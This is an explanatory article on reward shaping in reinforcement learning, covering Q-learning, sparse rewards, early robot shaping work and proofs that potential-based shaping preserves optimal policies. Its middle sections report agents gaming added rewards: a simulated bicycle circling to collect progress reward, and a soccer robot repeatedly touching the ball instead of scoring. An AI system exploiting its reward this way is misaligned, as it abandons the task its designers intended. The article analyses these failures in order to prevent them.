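# Reward shaping and intrinsic motivation as early approaches to reward design in reinforcement learning

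## Task rewards and the reasons for adding to them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. When the agent acts, its surroundings change and it receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. A designer uses the reward to state what the agent should achieve. For example, the agent might receive +1 for winning a game of chess and −1 for losing, or +1 for leaving a maze and 0 for everything else. A reward that states the goal in this way is called the task reward, R.

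Task rewards are often easy to write down but very hard to learn from. An agent rewarded only for leaving a maze, for example, receives nothing but zeros until it first gets out. From about 1990, researchers responded by adding a second reward, F, to the task reward, R. In reward shaping, F rewards progress towards the task, usually based on what the designer already knows about it. In intrinsic motivation, F rewards features of the agent's own experience, such as novelty or surprise, whatever the task is. Both methods can help an agent that would otherwise fail to learn, but they can also lead it to do something other than the task.

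### States, values and Q-learning

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of states s, actions a, transition probabilities P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

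The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35. A policy π gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Two functions measure how good a policy is. V^π(s) is the expected return of an agent that starts in s and follows π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows π.

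An optimal policy is one whose expected return no other policy beats in any state. There may be several, but they all share the same values, V∗ and Q∗, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a')]

The sum is over the possible next states s', and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do next. An agent that knows Q∗ can act optimally by taking the action with the highest value in each state.

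An agent does not normally know P or R, so it has to estimate Q∗ from experience. Q-learning does this by keeping a table of estimates and, after every step, moving the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. In symbols, with a step size α between 0 and 1:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, states that an agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often for its value estimates to converge to Q∗. This can be assumed in a proof, but in practice much of the trouble with rewards comes from agents that never reach the interesting states.

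### Why a reward at the goal is hard to learn from

A reward is sparse when it is zero almost everywhere. Whitehead (1991) analysed the purest case, in which the agent receives 1 on entering a goal state and 0 for every other step. If the Q-table starts at zero, every update before the first success replaces a zero with another zero, so no action has a higher value than any other. Whitehead's proof relies on the fact that the learner therefore follows a random walk until it first reaches the goal, and takes as long as a random walk would to get there.

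Temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to an outcome, is separate from the difficulty of finding the goal, and a learner can face it alone. A chess program, for example, gets a reward at the end of every game. But after a loss, it has a single reward of −1 to spread over forty moves, of which perhaps only one was bad.

In a standard example, which *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* calls "keylock", an agent starts in state 1 of a chain of n states. In every state, one of two actions advances the agent to the next state and the other returns it to state 1, but the agent does not know which is which. Entering state n gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and there are no other rewards. The optimal policy is trivial to calculate if the effects of the actions are known, so all of the difficulty lies in learning them. That policy is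 to advance in every state, and for n = 10 and γ = 0.9 it gives state 1 a value of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

An agent that picks its actions at random has to produce n − 1 advances in a row. Write Eₖ for the average number of steps it takes to produce k in a row. The agent must first produce k − 1, then take one more step, and half of the time that step sends it back to begin again:

Eₖ = Eₖ₋₁ + 1 + ½Eₖ

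This rearranges to Eₖ = 2Eₖ₋₁ + 2. Since E₁ = 2, it follows that Eₖ = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2, and with k = n − 1 the average wait for the first reward is 2ⁿ − 2 steps. That is 1,022 steps for n = 10 and 1,048,574 for n = 20, compared with 9 and 19 steps by the direct routes.

The second difficulty is that one-step Q-learning changes only the estimate for the action just taken, so the first success raises only the estimate for the final advance, out of state n − 1. State 1 still has no value when the next attempt begins, and the agent must reach state n − 1 by chance again before the estimate for the advance out of state n − 2 can change. With n = 10, it takes nine visits to the goal for value to spread back to state 1. If the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate and breaks ties at random, the whole process takes about 2,060 steps on average, roughly half of them after the first reward.

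These long waits depend on how far a wrong action sets the agent back, not only on how sparse the reward is. If a wrong action moves the agent back by one state instead of all the way (and leaves it where it is in state 1), the average wait for the first reward drops to n(n − 1) steps, which is 90 for n = 10 and 380 for n = 20, even though the reward is as sparse as before.

Whitehead's theorem shows the same for a broader class of tasks, those in which every action can be undone and every state offers the same mix of moves towards the goal and away from it. Expected search time depends on the probability that a random move, if it changes the distance to the goal at all, increases it. When this probability exceeds one half, search time grows exponentially with the depth of the state space. At exactly one half it grows linearly, for a start at a fixed distance from the goal, and below one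 half it grows more slowly still. In Whitehead's plots, with the goal ten steps from the start, search times already diverge quickly at 0.51. He thought the probability was likely to exceed one half in many interesting problems. One of his examples was a robot trying to build an engine by fitting parts together at random, which is much more likely to make a useless or harmful move than a helpful one.

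Occasional random actions do not help. Many learners use ε-greedy exploration, taking the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with small probability ε. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) analyzes this strategy on the "combination lock", a close relative of the chain in which a wrong action ends the attempt. It shows that the regret (the reward lost compared with optimal play) is exponential in the length of the chain. Before the first reward, no action looks better than another, so the agent has to guess the entire combination in one attempt. *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) reports, restating Whitehead's result, that ε-greedy Q-learning needs exponentially many observations on a chain. Without Whitehead's condition on the odds, this claim is too broad, because it also covers the chain in which the agent steps back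 by one.

*Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) treats the combination-lock version of the chain as very representative of sparse-reward problems and compares it with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game notorious for how rarely a beginner scores. There are two reasons to be cautious about applying the example to real tasks. First, learners that use a neural network instead of a table can generalise from one state to another. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) points out that if the same action is correct in every state, a network soon predicts that action everywhere and solves the chain in one go. The full exponential difficulty returns only when the correct action varies at random from state to state. Second, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) notes that random exploration often works in practice, although theory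 predicts exponential difficulty in the worst case. The chain is best read as a worst case, which shows what can go wrong when progress takes many steps, is easily lost and earns no reward along the way, but gives little indication of how often real tasks are like that.

### Three jobs for one number

Designers have used reward functions for different purposes. A reward can specify the task, as the 1 at the end of the chain does. Shaping adds a reward to guide the learner towards the task. For example, a small reward for every advance would take the agent down the chain almost at once, but the designer must already know which action advances. Intrinsic motivation adds a reward to make the learner explore, for instance by rewarding it for entering states it has seldom visited, which requires only a count of visits. Yuan considers intrinsic motivation especially useful where the rewards from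 the task are sparse or missing.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Exploration with and without a Map*, studied Q-learning with a reward of −1 for every action until the agent reaches a goal. This reward is about as simple as a reward of 1 at the end, and on the chain it has the same optimal policy, but it changes how the agent explores. Each time the agent tries an action, the estimate for that action falls below zero, while the estimates for untried actions stay at zero. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate therefore favors untried actions and needs no randomness to explore. Koenig and Simmons report that in any deterministic world of n states where every state is reachable from every other, such a learner reaches a goal within a number of steps of order n³. Ignoring constants, n³ is 8,000 for n = 20, while 2ⁿ is more than a million. *The Effect of Representation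 and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* adds that changing the initial values of the table, without changing the reward, can also make the search tractable. The difficulty of a sparse-reward task therefore depends partly on how the designer formulates it.

Whitehead kept advice to the learner separate from the task reward. He imagined an external critic who watches the learner and sometimes gives a fixed bonus for an optimal action and an equal penalty for any other. The learner stores this feedback in its own table, where old advice fades, and chooses the action with the highest sum of Q-value and stored advice. It updates its Q-values from the task reward only. For the tasks his theorem covers, the expected search time with a critic is at most linear in the number of states, even if the critic rarely gives feedback. But the critic must already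 know the optimal action, which is a demanding requirement when the agent is being trained to find it.

The simpler and more common arrangement is to add F to R and let the agent learn from the total. The agent then can't distinguish the reward that defines the goal from the reward that was only meant to help. It maximises the return from R + F, and the optimal policies for R + F may differ from those for R. For example, a chess program that receives a small reward for each captured piece might learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

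Even a penalty of −1 per step can change the optimal policy. In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state and changes no decision. The penalty is also safe in the chain that sends the agent back to the start, because the agent can only stop incurring it by reaching the goal. But in the combination-lock version with n = 10, no discounting, and a reward of 1 at the end, nine correct actions give a return of 1 − 9 = −8, while a wrong first action ends the attempt with a return of −1. The optimal policy is then to end the attempt immediately. A penalty smaller than one eighth would have left the optimal policy unchanged, but for n = 20 the limit is one eighteenth, so a designer who does not know how long the solution is cannot know which penalties are safe.

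Rewards added to help the learner can also change its goal. For shaping, the question of when this happens has a precise answer based on potential-based shaping, a form of added reward that provably leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The answer is less clear for intrinsic rewards, which are designed to be independent of the task. The question also assumes that R was right to begin with. Researchers who doubted this posed what they called the reward design problem, which is to choose a reward so that a given agent, by pursuing it, serves what the designer wants.

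## Shaping before there was a theory of it

For most of the 1990s, designers who added a reward to the task reward could not prove that the addition was safe. They relied on judgment and on shaping, an idea from psychology. B. F. Skinner gave this name to his method of training animals, in which he first rewarded any action that roughly resembled the desired behaviour, then only closer and closer versions of it.

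### From animal training to reward functions

Skinner worked on operant conditioning, in which an animal learns to repeat actions that have brought it food or spared it pain. In the best-known set-up, the Skinner box, the animal learns to press a lever for food. A trainer could wait for the animal to press the lever by accident, but this may take a long time. *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Laud, 2004) describes a quicker method, in which the trainer first feeds the animal as soon as it approaches the lever. Once the animal approaches reliably, the trainer can withhold food until it touches the lever, and later until it presses the lever.

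Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) give the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The owner rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The owner changes what earns a reward as the dog improves.

This moving standard mostly disappeared when shaping entered machine learning. The designer usually wrote the added reward F as a formula before training began, and the formula stayed the same throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, a paper on teaching a simulated robot to walk on two legs, notes that earlier shaping functions were static, meaning that the added rewards did not vary with the agent's experience. One practical reason, as Parr points out, is that it is not clear anyone wants to constantly adjust a robot's rewards, though doing so for a pet or a child may be practical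 and even satisfying. Some researchers did keep a human trainer, who watched the agent and signaled approval or disapproval, for example with a button.

If the dog started walking in and out of the closet to collect treats, its owner would stop giving treats for that. A fixed formula would keep rewarding each entry, so an agent that maximises its total reward may have no reason to touch the slippers.

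### Three methods called shaping

Researchers have used the word "shaping" for at least three different methods. One is to train the agent on a sequence of tasks, starting with an easy one, so that it can apply what it learns to the harder ones. This method, now usually called curriculum learning, is still used. *Path following and stabilization of a bicycle model* (Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues, 2026) used it to train agents that steer a simulated bicycle through slaloms and lane changes at 2 to 7 metres per second.

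Another method is to make the physics easier, which Randløv (2000) proposed in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*. A bicycle, for example, could start out hard to tip over and become less stable as the agent improves. The remaining method keeps the task and its physics unchanged and adds a reward F for progress. Most of the later theory is about this added reward, and from here on "shaping" means adding it.

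The methods differ in what the agent is trying to achieve at the end of training. A sequence of tasks or easier worlds ends with the real task and its own reward. Habits from the earlier stages may slow the agent down, but they do not change what counts as success. With an added reward, the agent is still maximising R + F at the end. The designer could remove F late in training, but the agent would then have to unlearn anything it did only for F.

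*Autonomous Shaping* (Konidaris and Barto, 2005) combines practice on easier tasks with added reward. The agent learns from a series of relatively easy tasks to predict reward in states it has not seen. It then uses these predictions as its added reward on harder tasks, so nobody has to write a shaping function by hand. Konidaris and Barto wanted this because shaping rewards take effort to design and can alter the optimal solution.

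### The first robots

In 1992, Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto published one of the earliest examples of shaping. They used it to train a robot to press keys on a keyboard, according to *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2014). A reward for correct presses alone would be sparse, but a designer can easily measure whether the hand is getting closer to the right key.

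Mataric (1994), in *Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning*, wanted a group of mobile robots to learn to forage, which means finding objects and bringing them home, while other robots moved around in the same space. She thought the delayed rewards common in Q-learning kept agents from learning quickly. She first reduced how much the robots had to learn. Each robot chose among ready-made behaviours instead of motor commands, and based its choice on a few conditions instead of its full sensor readings.

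She then replaced the single reward for the finished task with two kinds of more frequent reward. Some were for subgoals, the separate events that make up foraging. The others came from what she called progress estimators, functions that give a positive or negative reward according to immediate, measurable progress towards a particular goal. For example, a progress estimator for a robot heading home could give a positive reward when the robot gets nearer and a negative one when it gets further away.

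Mataric used progress estimators for several reasons besides speed. Her robots had noisy sensors, and frequent feedback made the learner less sensitive to occasional errors. It also encouraged exploration and reduced thrashing, in which a robot keeps switching between behaviours without making progress. Finally, it helped with credit assignment by lowering the chance that a robot would get credit for a bad choice that happened to end well. Without it, a robot that wandered aimlessly into its home area while carrying an object would receive the full reward for wandering.

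In her experiments, given the same training time, robots performed better when they received more levels of shaping. This is good evidence that the added rewards helped within that time, though it doesn't show that the robots could never have learned without them. But training time on real robots is strictly limited, because batteries run down and parts wear out.

In *Robot shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) stayed closer to the psychological idea of a trainer. They connected simulated and real robots to Alecsys, a learning program of the type called a classifier system. It holds a population of if-then rules, strengthens those that lead to reward, and uses a genetic algorithm to create new rules from the strong ones. They fixed the target behaviour in advance, and the robot received rewards that conveyed a trainer's suggestions as it carried out the task. Most of the experiments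 dealt with simple reactions to what the robot sensed, and one added a simple memory. They concluded that the approach was practical for developing autonomous agents. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of their 1998 book on the work, Shalizi describes the aim as getting robots to learn by trial, error and reward, without explicitly programming the behaviour.

The difficulty of scaling reinforcement learning was another argument for added rewards. Laud quotes a well-known 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, who found that many reinforcement learning techniques worked on small problems but very few scaled to larger ones. They thought researchers would have to give up learning from a blank slate and build in some bias. An added reward is a convenient way to do this because every reinforcement learning algorithm already accepts a reward, so the designer can pass on knowledge without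 changing the algorithm. Laud adds that successes without prior knowledge usually involved a simplified model of the task or a very large amount of experience.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) reports both a success and the most famous failure of early shaping. The agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. Randløv and Alstrøm trained it with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next and spreads each update back over earlier steps.

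A reward only at the goal would have helped little, because a fall ends the attempt no matter how far the agent has ridden, just as a wrong action does in the combination lock. So Randløv and Alstrøm added a reward for riding towards the goal, but in their first experiments they did not penalize riding away from it.

The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen's (2016) course slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quote their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". The agent collected reward while riding towards the goal on one side of each circle and received no penalty while riding away on the other, so it could collect the same reward again on the next lap.

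In a simplified version, suppose the agent receives c for every metre of progress towards a distant goal and no penalty for moving away. On a circle of radius r, it gets 2r metres closer during one half of the lap and 2r metres further away during the other, so it earns 2rc per lap. A lap is 2πr metres long, so circling earns c/π, or about 0.32c, per metre ridden, whatever the radius.

Riding straight at the goal earns c per metre, about three times as much as circling, but the added reward stops when the agent arrives. If the goal is 1 kilometre away, the direct ride earns 1,000c in added reward, and a circling agent earns the same after about 3.1 kilometres. Without discounting, circling for long enough earns more than riding to the goal, however large the fixed reward for arriving.

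Discounting makes the calculation less clear-cut. If the goal is far away compared with how far ahead the agent looks, riding straight is better because it collects more reward before discounting makes later rewards small. Circling would then be most rewarding close to the goal, where arriving would end the added reward. But the agent in the experiment circled around its start. Circling yielded a net reward, but that may not fully explain the behaviour. The agent may have learned to circle before it learned to hold a course, and then had little incentive to risk a change.

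Parr similarly suggests that an agent may go in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. In his version, however, the added reward is for balancing, not for driving towards the goal. An agent could also exploit that reward by staying upright as long as possible without going anywhere in particular, but Randløv and Alstrøm described a different failure.

### The soccer robot and the general problem

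Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) retell a second case, from robot soccer, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The task was to score goals. Since a player has to get to the ball before it can score, the designers added a reward for touching the ball. The agent learned to stay next to the ball and "vibrate", touching it again and again without trying to score.

Such a reward can do damage even when it is tiny compared with the reward for a goal. Suppose that scoring gives 1 and ends the attempt, that each touch gives b, and that a vibrating agent touches the ball on every other step. The return from vibrating forever is

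b + γ²b + γ⁴b + … = b/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.99, this is about 50b, so if b is more than about 0.02, an agent in front of an open goal gets a higher return by never scoring. With γ = 0.999, that threshold drops to about 0.002. To choose a safe b, a designer therefore needs to know how often the agent can touch the ball as well as how strongly it discounts. Parr calls this kind of balancing hard.

In both cases, the agent can repeatedly return to the situation it started from with a net gain in reward. Klassen gives a minimal example. Every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth can eventually collect more than the 100 at the goal.

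The same thing can happen in the chain of n states if the agent gets a bonus for every advance. The agent can advance to the last state before the goal, deliberately take the wrong action to return to state 1, and collect all the bonuses again. With n = 10, γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, repeating this loop gives a higher return than finishing if the bonus is larger than about 0.136. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is about 0.011.

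A loop with positive reward changes the optimal policy only if repeating the loop is worth more than finishing the task. If a lap takes k steps and has a discounted value of L, repeating it forever is worth L/(1 − γᵏ), which grows quickly as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The agents that look furthest ahead, which a designer would want for a long task, are therefore the most likely to prefer the loop. An agent in a boat-racing game found such a loop as late as 2016.

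### Repairs by hand

The most direct fix is to penalise moves in the wrong direction. Laud describes shaping this way from the outset, with a trainer who rewards an animal for moving closer to the lever and penalises it for doing nothing or moving away. For the bicycle, a penalty of c for every metre the agent moves away from the goal would cancel the 2rc it earns on the other half of the lap. Mataric's progress estimators already allowed such penalties, since they could be negative as well as positive.

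If the penalty is smaller than the reward for progress, the agent still gains reward by circling, though less than it would without the penalty. If the penalty is larger, the agent may refuse a detour that the task requires, such as riding around a lake to reach a goal on the other side.

Subgoals need a different repair. If a foraging robot is rewarded each time it picks up an object, it can put the object down and pick it up again, so the designer has to penalise dropping it anywhere but home. For the soccer robot, the designer could reward only the first touch of the ball, but the state would then have to include whether the robot has already touched it. Otherwise the same action in the same state would sometimes earn the reward and sometimes not, and the task would no longer be a Markov decision process.

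Designers also changed what they rewarded. In later work on the bicycle, the added reward decreased as the bicycle leaned over and as its heading turned away from the goal. This gives the agent information about balance and direction at every moment, but the agent can still gain reward by riding in circles if the added reward is positive on average over a full circle. To prevent this, the designer has to choose a suitable scale and zero point for the reward, and those choices depend on how the bicycle moves.

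Randløv and Alstrøm proposed a hierarchy of reinforcement signals to keep the extra reward separate from the basic task, and they report solving the combined problem of balancing and reaching the goal. Their first reward was poor, but anyone who looks at the bicycle's path can see at once that it is going in circles, and can then correct the reward and retrain the agent.

Removing loops this way depends on noticing the failures they cause. After removing one loop, a designer does not know whether others remain, and a task with many states and several added rewards has too many loops to check by hand. Ng and colleagues traced some of the well-known "bugs" in shaping to added rewards that were not potential-based, and proved that potential-based rewards never make such a loop worth more than finishing the task unless it already was.

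## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves optimal policies

In potential-based shaping, the designer scores states instead of moves. A function Φ, the potential, gives each state a number for how promising it is. On every step, the agent receives the discounted change in that number on top of the task reward:

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Φ determines both the reward for progress and the penalty for lost ground, so the designer no longer has to set them separately. For example, if Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle agent would get no net shaping reward for riding in a circle.

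Ng and colleagues proved policy invariance for this kind of added reward, meaning that a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. The result holds for any transition probabilities and any task reward, so a designer can rely on it without knowing how the environment works. Under mild conditions, it also holds for any Φ, including a bad one. A potential that is highest in the corner farthest from the goal might slow the agent down a great deal, but going to the goal would still be optimal.

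The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus (1975) with an earlier, similar result under the name "transformation method". Ng and colleagues derived it again, applied it to shaping, and gave a partial converse about all other added rewards.

### Proof from the Bellman equation

The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation for the task reward:

Q∗(s, a) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γ max Q∗(s', a')]

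Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then, inside the brackets, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = Σ P(s' | s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

Φ(s) can move inside the sum because the probabilities add up to 1. Φ(s') can move inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a'. The terms γΦ(s') − Φ(s) are exactly F, so the equation now has the form of a Bellman optimality equation for the reward R + F, with Q∗ − Φ in place of Q∗. With discounting and bounded rewards, that equation has only one bounded solution. If Q' stands for the optimal values under R + F, it follows that

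Q'(s, a) = Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action in that state. If two actions have values of 5 and 3 under R, and the state has a potential of 4, their values under R + F are 1 and −1, and the better action is still better by 2. The best actions in every state are therefore the same under both rewards, and so are the optimal policies.

### Proof by adding up the rewards

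Another proof follows the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and adds up the discounted added rewards:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same is true of γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. The sum telescopes, and after k steps only two terms are left:

γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

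As k grows, γᵏ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent can't influence where it starts, so every policy receives the same total added reward, and the best policy depends only on the task reward.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare this to potential energy in physics. The energy needed to lift a weight against gravity depends on the starting and final heights, but not on the path between them. In the same way, the route the agent takes does not affect its total added reward.

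The argument requires Φ to be bounded, meaning that its values stay between two fixed limits. This is always true when the number of states is finite. With infinitely many states, Φ can grow as fast as γᵏ shrinks, so the leftover term never disappears. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts at 0 on the number line and moves one step further from 0 each time, so its only choice is whether to go left or right. Suppose γ = 0.9 and F is 1 for every step to the right and 0 for every step to the left. These rewards can be produced by a potential that is zero at 0 and everywhere to the left, and takes the values 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on without limit to the right. Going right adds a total discounted reward of 10 and going left adds nothing, so F can change which direction is optimal.

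Without discounting, γᵏ stays at 1 and the leftover term does not shrink. According to Klassen, the task must then have an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where it earns no further reward. Every policy must also reach this state with probability 1 from any starting state. All trajectories then end in the absorbing state, so the total added reward is that state's potential minus Φ(s₀). Setting that potential to zero makes the total −Φ(s₀) again. The designer can always do this, because without discounting, adding the same constant to Φ in every state does not change F.

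### A loop that no longer pays

In Klassen's example, an agent that got a bonus for steps in the right direction could gain reward by moving forward and back. The same example extends to a loop. Suppose four states A, B, C and D form a ring. Every step around the ring has a task reward of −1, and from C the agent can also step to the goal for a reward of 100. The steps from A to B and from B to C lead towards the goal, while those from C to D and from D to A lead away from it. Rewards are not discounted.

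If the designer adds a bonus of 3 to each of the two steps towards the goal, a full lap earns −4 + 6 = 2. The agent can then keep increasing its return by circling before it goes to the goal. A potential Φ that gives the same bonuses is −6 at A, −3 at B, 0 at C, −3 at D and 0 at the goal. The agent still gains 3 for each step forward, but now loses 3 for each step back.

| Step | Task reward only | With the bonus | With the potential |
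|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| B to C | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C to D | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| D to A | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Full lap | −4 | 2 | −4 |

A lap with the potential gives a total reward of −4, the same as under the task reward alone. The direct route from A to the goal has a return of 98 under the task reward and 2 + 2 + 100 = 104 with the potential. The difference is 6, which equals −Φ(A), as in the proof. From D, the returns are 97 and 100, and the difference of 3 equals −Φ(D).

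The ring does not meet the condition for undiscounted tasks, because an agent could circle forever without reaching the goal. The conclusion still holds here, because each lap lowers the return by 4.

With discounting, the added rewards around a loop may not sum to zero. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, writes that no cycle yields a net benefit from potential-based shaping, but this is not quite right when potentials are negative. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that the agent stands still in a state with a potential of −10. On every step it receives

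0.9 × (−10) − (−10) = 1

This reward gives the agent no advantage for standing still. Standing still forever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in added reward, and walking to a goal with zero potential also earns a total of 10, however long the walk takes. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore makes the more careful claim that steps around a loop can earn positive added reward, but their discounted sum reduces to the same term for every policy, so looping cannot raise the return.

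### Policies that are almost optimal

In practice, learners usually stop at a policy that is good but not optimal, so a guarantee that covered only optimal policies would be of limited use. Suppose the optimal policy for a task has a return of 100 and a useless policy has a return of 0, and an added reward gives the useless policy 99.9 and the optimal policy nothing. The optimal policy is still optimal, but a learner that stops within 0.2 of the best possible return could end up with the useless one.

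Potential-based shaping rules this out. The sum of the added rewards is −Φ(s₀) for every trajectory, so for any policy π, good or bad, its value V'^π under R + F is

V'^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s)

The optimal value shifts by the same amount, so the gap between π and an optimal policy does not change. A policy within 0.2 of the optimum for R + F is also within 0.2 of the optimum for R. Shaping also preserves the difference in return between any two policies, and therefore their ranking.

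The added reward in the example above is harmless only for one task reward. Jenner and colleagues prove that if an added reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every task reward and every environment consistent with what the designer knows, it also leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged.

### Why other added rewards are not always safe

*Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates the converse in full. For fixed states, actions and γ, if an added reward F is not potential-based, meaning that no Φ satisfies F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), then there are transition probabilities and a task reward R such that no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R.

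To see why, suppose that all routes from a given state have the same discounted total of F, and that this is true of every state. Define Φ(s) as minus the total from s. The total from s is the next added reward plus γ times the total from s', so

−Φ(s) = F(s, a, s') − γΦ(s')

This rearranges to F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so F is potential-based. Therefore, if F is not potential-based, there must be two routes from the same state with different totals.

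We can then construct an environment in which the agent's only choice is between these two routes. If R is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal for R, but only the route with the larger total of F is optimal for R + F. This shows that F can change the set of optimal policies, and it is the idea behind Jenner and colleagues' proof.

One more step proves the stronger result that no optimal policy for R + F is optimal for R. Suppose R gives a reward with discounted value d/2 to the route with the smaller total of F and nothing to the other. The rewarded route is then the only optimal one for R, but the other route is better by d/2 under R + F.

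For example, suppose an agent in state A can reach state C directly or through state B, with no discounting, and the designer adds a reward of 1 for entering B. No potential can produce this reward, because a potential would add the same total to both routes from A to C, while this reward adds 1 only to the route through B. If the task gives 0.5 for going directly and 0 for going through B, the direct route is optimal for the task. With the added reward, the agent gets 1 for going through B and only 0.5 for going directly.

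The construction starts from a given F and chooses R and the transition probabilities to make it fail. The converse therefore does not imply that every non-potential-based reward is harmful in a given environment. In the ten-state chain with γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.1 for every advance is not potential-based, but advancing in every state is still optimal because the bonus is below the threshold of about 0.136 at which going back to collect more bonuses becomes worthwhile. Similarly, setting F equal to R doubles every reward and changes no optimal policy, although R is rarely potential-based. This F is safe because the designer chose it to match R, and it could be harmful if the task reward were different.

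*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies in each particular task. A designer who knows the environment exactly can use any of these. But checking whether a given bonus is small enough usually requires knowing the value of the optimal policy, or a good bound on it, and a designer who already knows this has much less need for a learning agent.

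The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so that any action might lead from any state to any other. Most designers have partial knowledge. In a grid, for example, a designer may not know where the walls are but knows that the agent can only move to neighbouring squares. Jenner and colleagues show that such knowledge often does not make other added rewards safe. They assume only that whenever two different states could follow the current one, the agent might have separate actions that lead to them. Under this assumption, potential-based rewards with a bounded Φ are still the only ones that are safe in every environment the designer considers possible.

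### Potentials from distances and subgoals

Ng and colleagues also gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, the two kinds of knowledge that earlier designers had most often turned into bonuses. They tested both kinds of potential in grid worlds, and the details below follow Klassen's account.

In the simpler test, the agent starts in one corner of an n × n grid and has to reach the opposite corner. At each step it chooses one of four directions and moves that way with probability 0.8. Otherwise, it moves in a random direction. Each step has a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Because the random moves sometimes take the agent towards the goal, every policy reaches it eventually, so the task meets the condition for undiscounted shaping.

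The potential is an estimate of the reward still to come. Away from the edges, a random slip is as likely to take the agent closer to the goal as further away, so slips cancel out on average. An agent that always tries to move towards the goal therefore gets about 0.8 squares closer per step. The Manhattan distance to the goal is the number of rows plus the number of columns the agent still has to cross. Dividing it by 0.8 gives the approximate number of steps left, each of which costs 1:

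Φ(s) = −(Manhattan distance from s to the goal)/0.8

For example, the potential is −10 at a distance of eight squares. Ng and colleagues compared learning with this potential, and with another half its size, to learning from the task reward alone.

Moving one square closer to the goal raises the full potential by 1.25, so the agent receives −1 + 1.25 = 0.25 for that step. Moving one square further away gives −1 − 1.25 = −2.25. Averaged over slips, trying to move towards the goal gives 0, and trying to move away gives −2. Without shaping, both give −1, and the agent can only tell them apart by what happens later. With the half-sized potential, the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, so the immediate difference between the two actions is half as large as with the full potential.

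In the other test, the grid contains numbered flags, and the agent has to pick them up in order before going to the goal. There are four flags, so the agent has five subgoals, including the goal itself. The state records which flags the agent has already picked up. If n is the number of subgoals reached so far and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal, the potential is

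Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5)/5) × t

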